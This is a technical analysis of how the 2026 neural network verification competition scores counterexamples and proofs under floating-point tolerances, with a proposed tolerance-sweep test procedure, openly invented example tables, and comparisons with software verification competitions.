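Take a single input x between 0 and 1, and suppose the margin is

μ(x) = 0.0005 + 1000(1 − x).

The minimum margin is 0.0005, at x = 1, so the correct answer is UNSAT. Suppose the organisers accept counterexamples that violate each constraint by up to 10⁻⁶. At x = 1.000001, the margin is 0.0005 − 0.001 = −0.0005. Replay confirms that the network changes its answer there, so the organisers accept SAT, even though the point lies outside the region.

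If the organisers let this counterexample overrule UNSAT answers, a tool with a correct proof loses 150 points. Otherwise, the two contradictory answers earn 10 points each.

A tolerance on the outputs has a more predictable effect. If the input must lie inside the region and only the margin may be off by 10⁻⁶, no point in this example counts as a counterexample, because the margin is at least 0.0005 everywhere in the region. The same tolerance on the input has a larger effect because the network amplifies it 1,000 times.

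### The 2026 rule

In the 2026 edition, the submitted input must satisfy the original specification exactly. The organisers then run it through the network with fixed versions of ONNX Runtime and its supporting software, and compare the outputs with the specification.

| Submitted input | Reference outputs | Result | Points for SAT | Effect on UNSAT answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inside the region | Violate the property exactly | CORRECT | 10 | Penalty of 150 |
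| Inside the region | Miss a violation by at most 10⁻⁴ | CORRECT_WITH_TOLERANCE | 10 | None |
| Inside the region | Miss by more than 10⁻⁴ | Incorrect | −150 | None |
| Outside the region | Any | Incorrect | −150 | None |

The competition can reasonably be stricter about inputs because a tool fully controls the input it submits. For example, single precision stores 0.1 as about 0.1000000015, so a search that ends at an upper limit of 0.1 may submit a point just outside the region. The tool can prevent this by rounding each coordinate inwards and replaying the result. But the tool cannot control how the reference program rounds or orders its additions.

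Ladner and colleagues describe the scoring somewhat inconsistently. They write that only exact counterexamples received the regular score for a correct SAT answer, but also that counterexamples within the tolerance received "full points". The results support the second statement. On an adaptive cruise control benchmark of 50 instances, α,β-CROWN got credit for 34 UNSAT answers, and PyRAT and Vibecheck each got credit for 17 SAT answers. None of the three received a penalty. Since 34 + 17 = 51, at least one instance earned points for both answers. PyRAT also scored 490 points for 49 answers, so each answer earned the full 10.

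### Answers and penalties in 2026

The regular track had 3,373 instances. The table lists the tools in order of their final score.

| Tool | Credited UNSAT | Credited SAT | Penalties | Benchmarks with penalties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 1,982 | 1,182 | 1 | SoundnessBench |
| Vibecheck | 1,947 | 1,161 | 0 | |
| PyRAT | 1,586 | 1,093 | 0 | |
| NeuralSAT | 1,639 | 998 | 94 | safeNLP (86), SoundnessBench (8) |
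| NNV | 1,028 | 963 | 0 | |
| CORA | 878 | 898 | 1 | SAT ReLU |
| Bright | 1,026 | 1,022 | 0 | |
| n2v | 632 | 1,045 | 0 | |
| SuperSimple | 544 | 1,007 | 14 | SAT ReLU |
| ACT | 799 | 759 | 10 | Distribution shift (7), ACAS Xu (3) |
| nnenum | 683 | 695 | 58 | safeNLP (54) and three others (4) |
| SobolBox | 204 | 355 | 2 | cGAN |
| Agate | 254 | 0 | 955 | safeNLP (661) and 16 others (294) |

The published tables do not count CORRECT_WITH_TOLERANCE separately from other SAT answers, so they don't show how often tools benefited from the new class. They also count wrong answers and missing counterexamples together. Agate received 84% of all penalties, and its developer attributes its invalid counterexamples to a last-minute bug in the code that processed them. NeuralSAT and nnenum received 140 of the remaining 180 penalties on safeNLP. Those 140 may have been for false certificates or rejected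 counterexamples, and the exact check on inputs could have caused some of the rejections.

A single penalty can change a benchmark's ranking. On SoundnessBench, the verifier α,β-CROWN answered 59 of 60 instances correctly and one incorrectly, for 440 points. Another verifier, Vibecheck, answered only 53 correctly but made no errors, and won with 530.

### What the rule leaves open

Under the 2026 rule, a near miss can no longer invalidate a correct proof, and the fixed software makes the check easier to reproduce. The hardware can still vary, because the organisers replay each counterexample on the processor of the machine type each team chose. Ten tools used one type and three used another, so in principle the same input could get a different result depending on which tool submitted it.

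The reference program also rounds. Suppose the exact minimum margin is 10⁻⁷, but the program computes −10⁻⁷ at the worst input. That input is then labeled a CORRECT counterexample, and a tool with a valid proof about the exact network loses 150 points. If the signs are reversed, a tool that falsely certifies the network avoids the penalty. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that fixing the environment makes such verdicts reproducible, but they still depend on the implementation.

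The output tolerance also gives tools an incentive to report false counterexamples. If the minimum margin is positive but well below 10⁻⁴, the original input is robust, but a tool that finds a point near the minimum can submit it as a counterexample and be almost sure of 10 points, the same score as for a proof. A tool that keeps trying to prove robustness may run out of time and get 0.

The larger gap is that nobody checks UNSAT answers unless another tool submits a counterexample. On a benchmark of 200 vision-transformer instances, ACT answered UNSAT every time, typically within about a second. No tool found a counterexample, so ACT got full marks. α,β-CROWN certified 123 instances, the second-highest number, and scored 61.5 instead of the 100 it would have received without ACT. ACT's answers may all be correct, but Marabou's perfect result on the same benchmark in 2023 turned out to be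 unsound. Brix and colleagues explain that Marabou used Gurobi for this benchmark, and that Gurobi can report "Infeasible" where counterexamples are expected.

SobolBox shows that guessing can raise a tool's score under these rules. In 2026, it earned full marks on two benchmarks, with credit for 79 UNSAT answers that it had not proved. Across the regular track, it got credit for 204 UNSAT answers and received two penalties. Even if both penalties were for false certificates, its error rate was about 1%, far below the break-even point.

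The organisers plan to explore using known answers as the ground truth where a benchmark provides them, and they want to evaluate soundness more rigorously. In the longer term, they want to require proofs for UNSAT answers. This would stop tools from earning points for unproved claims, but a tool with a valid proof could still receive a penalty unless the proof also covered the reference program's rounding.

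Proofs would not make missed certificates easier to detect. α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck both classified 418 of the safeNLP instances as UNSAT and the other 662 as SAT, and neither was penalized. If those answers are right, PyRAT missed 31 certificates and Bright missed 140. Each missed certificate scores zero, whether the verifier ran out of time or stopped early because of a tolerance.

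## How to measure and report sensitivity to tolerances

A tester can find out whether a tolerance caused a missed certificate by rerunning the same instance with only that tolerance changed. The sweep procedure below is a proposal, although several of its steps are established practice.

### A test procedure

1. Build robust instances with known minimum margins, from large to tiny. VeriStress-GT already supplies such instances, but Troxell and colleagues set the margins of their paired-neuron instances to 10⁻⁵, 10⁻⁴, 10⁻³, 1 and 100. A sweep needs every power of ten, from well above the largest tolerance to well below the smallest.
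2. Add non-robust instances whose minimum margins lie equally far below zero. Troxell and colleagues also built non-robust instances, but matching the sizes is new.
3. Keep the network, radius, hardware and software fixed, which is standard, and repeat the default run with several random seeds. Hojny and colleagues used three seeds to compare the modes of SCIP.
4. Change one tolerance at a time over several powers of ten. Troxell and colleagues vary one property of the instance at a time. Doing this with the verifier's own tolerances is the main new step.
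5. Repeat the runs in another number format, changing the verifier's format and the network's format separately. Murray compared formats for the network.
6. Rerun undecided instances with ten times the time limit. This step is also new.
7. Replay every counterexample, as the verification competition does, and replay the doubtful ones again in higher precision.

The paired-neuron construction can supply the instances for the first two steps. With a single input x, the correct class scores |x| + γ and the other classes score 0, so the minimum margin is γ, at x = 0. Raising the other scores to 2γ changes the margin to |x| − γ, which has a minimum of −γ. If γ is 10⁻⁵ and the region runs from −0.05 to 0.15, the modified network classifies the central input, 0.05, correctly. The counterexamples fill one ten-thousandth of the region, so a random search will usually miss them, although the tester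 knows where they are.

A trained network's margins are not known in advance, but a search over radii can show whether the network is robust at some of them. A certificate at one radius also covers every smaller radius, and a valid counterexample also refutes robustness at every larger one. Bosman and colleagues tried 20 radii between 0.001 and 0.4, then approached the switch from UNSAT to SAT from both sides in steps of 0.002 until a query reached its one-hour limit. If such a search ends with a certificate at 0.050 and a counterexample at 0.056, only the radii between them remain undecided. If the certificate at 0.050 is valid, a tolerance setting that fails to certify the same input at 0.040 has missed a certificate.

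The repeated default runs show how much the answers vary by chance. If 3% of answers change when only the seed changes, finding that 4% change after adjusting a tolerance is weak evidence that the tolerance matters.

The sweep for Gurobi's feasibility tolerance could run from 10⁻³ to the minimum of 10⁻⁹. A few extra runs should change two tolerances together, because tightening the integrality tolerance, for example, may have little effect if the feasibility tolerance still allows an error of the same size.

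Extending the time limit separates slow runs from runs that could never succeed. If a verifier returns "unknown" well before its limit, more time will not help unless another setting changes too. If it times out at both the original and extended limits, the cause is still undetermined, and the results should show this.

Replay requires the verifier to save its counterexamples, which not every verifier does by default. For this reason, König (2025), in *Automated machine learning for neural network verification*, treated instances with conflicting answers as UNSAT when comparing eight complete verifiers. This rule counts a false certificate as correct whenever another verifier has found a real counterexample.

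The test also needs a check, because it may miss small errors. Zhou and colleagues made α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT randomly discard a share of their unsolved subproblems. On four small networks, neither verifier issued a false certificate until the share reached at least 38%. A tester could raise every computed bound by 10⁻⁶ and see whether this produces more false certificates. If it does not, finding none in the real test is weak evidence that the verifier has no errors of that size.

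### What to count

For each setting, the tester should count missed certificates, false counterexamples and false certificates separately, and divide the missed certificates into SAT answers, early "unknown" answers and timeouts. A false counterexample on a robust instance is also a missed certificate, so the first two counts overlap. Two further quantities treat every answer as UNSAT, SAT or undecided:

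- The smallest margin certified is the smallest one at which the verifier certifies every instance, provided that it also certifies every instance with a larger margin. This keeps a single lucky proof from determining the result.
- The share of changed answers is the number of instances whose answer differs from the one at the default setting, divided by the number of instances.

*Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* sets a precedent by counting correct and incorrect verdicts separately in each category, which shows considerable differences that one overall error rate would hide. Incorrect verdicts were relatively rare for single neural layers, where only 44% of the programs call the standard mathematical functions. For whole networks, the share of solved instances fell below 10%.

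The next table shows invented results for a sweep over a solver's feasibility tolerance. The sweep uses 80 robust instances, ten at each margin from 10⁻¹ to 10⁻⁸, and 80 non-robust ones. Only the last column refers to the non-robust instances.

| Tolerance | Time limit | Certified | False counter-examples | Early "unknown" | Timeouts | Smallest margin certified | False certificates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
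| 10⁻⁴ | 60 s | 30 | 44 | 6 | 0 | 10⁻³ | 0 |
| 10⁻⁶ (default) | 60 s | 52 | 20 | 3 | 5 | 10⁻⁵ | 0 |
| 10⁻⁸ | 60 s | 61 | 4 | 1 | 14 | 10⁻⁶ | 0 |
| 10⁻⁹ | 60 s | 55 | 1 | 1 | 23 | 10⁻⁵ | 2 |
| 10⁻⁹ | 600 s | 66 | 1 | 1 | 12 | 10⁻⁶ | 2 |

At the default tolerance, the verifier misses 28 certificates, 20 of them because of false counterexamples. Tightening the tolerance to 10⁻⁸ adds a net nine certificates, but more than nine answers may have changed. For example, if the verifier gains 12 certificates, loses three to the time limit, and changes seven false SAT answers to undecided, then 22 of the 80 answers (27.5%) have changed.

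The number of certificates falls at a tolerance of 10⁻⁹, but the longer time limit recovers 11 of the 23 timeouts, so those 11 were only slow. The two false certificates remain, which is consistent with the tight tolerance causing the solver to wrongly report infeasibility.

The zeros in the last column are also uncertain because the samples are small. If a verifier issues no false certificates on 80 independent instances, its true false-certificate rate on such instances could still be as high as 3.7%, at the 95% confidence level.

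### From one figure to a range

Papers often report a network's robustness as certified accuracy, the share of test inputs that the network classifies correctly and the verifier certifies. If the verifier fails to certify some robust inputs, certified accuracy understates the share that are robust. Ladner and colleagues ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images for each of six image classifiers, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image, and reported the timeouts separately. If all the verifier's definite answers are right, the true share of robust images lies between the certified accuracy and that figure plus the share of timeouts.

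| Images and radius | Network | Certified | Timeouts | Possible range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Standard width | 66.04% | 6.58% | 66.04–72.62% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Wide | 60.28% | 14.33% | 60.28–74.61% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Standard width | 35.49% | 1.34% | 35.49–36.83% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Wide | 34.60% | 1.32% | 34.60–35.92% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Standard width | 27.81% | 2.36% | 27.81–30.17% |
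| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Wide | 28.35% | 4.01% | 28.35–32.36% |

The ranges overlap in all three pairs, so these results do not show which network in each pair is more robust. In the first pair, the standard-width network seems clearly ahead if we look only at certified accuracy, where it leads by almost six percentage points. The timeouts may have little to do with tolerances, but rerunning the undecided images at different tolerances could show how many timeouts depend on them.

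A sweep adds a second kind of range. Take another invented example, with 1,000 test images:

- 594 images receive a certificate at every setting
- 18 receive one at some settings but not at others
- 370 have a counterexample that passes the replay
- 18 remain undecided at every setting

A paper that used only the default settings might report a certified accuracy of 60.0%. After the sweep, it could report that 59.4% of images were certified at every setting and 61.2% at one or more. It should not adopt the higher figure without checking the certificates, because one of the settings may have produced false ones. If a proof checker accepts all the certificates, the true share of robust images is between 61.2% and 63.0%.

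The paper should then list the 36 images in the second and fourth groups separately. For each one, it could give the best proven lower bound on the margin and the smallest margin any search found. If the bound is −2 × 10⁻⁶ and the smallest margin found is 3 × 10⁻⁶, the image is borderline. If the bound is −4 and the smallest margin found is 3, the verifier's bounds are loose and a tolerance is unlikely to be the main cause.

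### What papers and leaderboards should disclose

Readers need to know the settings to repeat a sweep or to interpret even a single result near the boundary. The table lists what a paper or leaderboard should state and what the published report on the 2026 competition contains.

| Information | In the 2026 competition report |
|---|---|
| Every tolerance, including defaults, and any tuning per benchmark | No numerical tolerances in the 13 tool descriptions; some describe their tuning |
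| Versions of the verifier, solver and libraries | The exact code version for 12 tools and a competition repository for the other; no Gurobi version for the six tools that list Gurobi |
| Number format of the verifier and the network | Rarely stated for the verifier |
| Hardware | The machine type for each tool |
| Time limit | The number of instances and total time budget for each benchmark |
| Counterexample rule | Exact inputs, an output tolerance of 10⁻⁴, ONNX Runtime 1.26.0, ONNX 1.21.0 and Python 3.12 |
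| Independent check of certificates | Not required |

The descriptions link to code repositories, where a reader may find more of the settings. But a tool did not always use the code's default values on a given benchmark. α,β-CROWN's description lists both 32-bit and 64-bit arithmetic without matching them to benchmarks. It is also unclear which code version NeuralSAT used, because its 2025 and 2026 entries list the same one. Either the team submitted unchanged code or one of the entries is wrong.

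PyRAT's descriptions show why the hardware should be reported with the number format. Kaulen and colleagues record that in 2025, when PyRAT ran on a machine without a graphics processor, its developers described it as sound under floating-point arithmetic. In 2026, it ran on a machine with a graphics processor, and the new description limits floating-point soundness to the main processor. The description does not list which benchmarks used the graphics processor, so a reader cannot tell which certificates the guarantee covers.

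Tuning also differs between tools. NeuralSAT's developers state that it needs none. Agate's developer changed only the number of subproblems processed at once, reducing it for large models, and the NNV team chose a different approach for each benchmark. König ran every verifier at its default settings, because a typical user would do the same. Most verifiers have dozens of settings, and those that call a general-purpose solver also have all of that solver's settings. Two papers can therefore evaluate the same tool at different tolerances.

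Troxell and colleagues provide a good example for controlled tests. They publish the configuration of all 225 instances, along with a file of outcomes for each one. A tolerance sweep could use the same format, with one row for each combination of instance and setting.

### Practice in software verification and optimization

Software verification has a more developed system for checking answers. *Evaluating Software Verifiers for C, Java, and SV-LIB (Report on SV-COMP 2026)* (Beyer and Strejček, 2026) describes the field's annual competition, in which each task consists of a program, a property and the expected answer. Verifiers support their answers with a witness, which separate programs called validators then try to confirm or refute. A violation witness describes how the program breaks the property. A correctness witness contains information that helps to prove the property again, such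 as conditions that always hold at certain points in the program.

In the software verification competition, a confirmed proof earns 2 points and a wrong one loses 32, while a confirmed violation earns 1 point and a false alarm loses 16. For either answer, guessing raises the expected score only if the chance of error is below 1/17, close to the 1/16 in the neural network competition. But the two competitions treat unproved answers differently. In software verification, a wrong proof loses points even if no other tool finds the violation, because the organizers know the expected answer. If the answer is right but no validator confirms the required witness, the result is "correct-unconfirmed" and earns no points. The neural network competition could use the same category for UNSAT answers without a checked proof.

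The competition does not support correctness witnesses for its category of floating-point programs, where numerical problems are most likely, so a correct "true" answer there earns points without one. Voting also determines many of the expected answers for the validators. A result counts only if at least two validators have decided the witness and 75% of them agree. Validators with the same numerical weakness could therefore outvote a correct one.

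Beyer and Strejček also report that a verifier gets 15 minutes of processor time per task, while a validator gets 90 seconds for a violation witness and five minutes for a correctness witness. The organizers lowered the limit for correctness witnesses from 15 minutes to encourage witnesses that are much easier to check than the original problem. A similar limit for neural network proofs would reward short proofs, but it might exclude borderline instances that need long ones.

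In mixed-integer optimization, checking a solution is much easier than checking a proof. MIPLIB, the standard library of test problems, provides a program that checks whether a reported solution satisfies the constraints within a tolerance. This corresponds to replaying a counterexample in neural network verification. It cannot confirm that a problem has no solution, because that requires a proof in a format such as VIPR. A neural network benchmark needs to check both counterexamples and proofs.

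### Whether a sweep is worth the effort

A tolerance sweep can use a small set of instances, since a full sweep over a large study would take too long. König's comparison used about one year of GPU time and 16 years of CPU time, and repeating it at 12 more settings would multiply that by 13. With 60 instances, 12 settings and a limit of 100 seconds per run, a sweep takes at most 20 hours per tool. The time limits in the regular track of the 2026 competition add up to 132 hours per tool, so the sweep would add about 15%. Ladner and colleagues have also published the competition's evaluation platform, which teams can use to run the benchmarks on their own servers instead of rented machines.

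For larger test sets, it is enough to rerun the undecided instances and those with a proven bound or a violation close to zero. Some of these reruns will be unnecessary, because a verifier that stops at the first positive bound may report a tiny bound for an input whose true margin is well above zero.

Borderline instances are too rare to matter in well-scaled networks with tight neuron bounds, but not in every network. Suppose the minimum margins in a test set are spread evenly between −10 and 10. Only one instance in ten million then has a margin within 10⁻⁶ of zero, so a tolerance that shifts the margin by no more than this is almost irrelevant. If the network's layers amplify the error to 0.02, however, about 20 instances in 10,000 are at risk.

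Some tests, such as searches for the largest certifiable radius, also produce borderline instances by design. Bosman and colleagues observed many timeouts where the answers switch from UNSAT to SAT, though these may reflect the difficulty of the instances as much as tolerances. The MetaRoom benchmark tests image classifiers against camera movements as small as 10⁻⁵ metres. If such a movement changes a pixel by only 10⁻⁵, a tolerance of 10⁻⁶ at each end widens that pixel's range by 20%.

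Competition results suggest that the effect of tolerances is small but not negligible. When Kaulen and colleagues rescored the 2025 results, NeuralSAT, CORA, NNV and PyRAT lost credit for 51 of their 4,129 UNSAT answers (1.2%). However, the rescoring changed how answers were judged, and the tools' own tolerances could have a larger or smaller effect.

Tighter tolerances sometimes only slow a verifier down, as tool developers may also object, and a sweep can show when this happens. If a tighter setting produces the same answers but more timeouts, the developer should keep the default. In the invented sweep, however, the best setting at 60 seconds is 10⁻⁸, which certifies more instances than either 10⁻⁶ or 10⁻⁹. A developer who tried only the default and the tightest setting would have gained three certificates instead of nine, along with two false ones.
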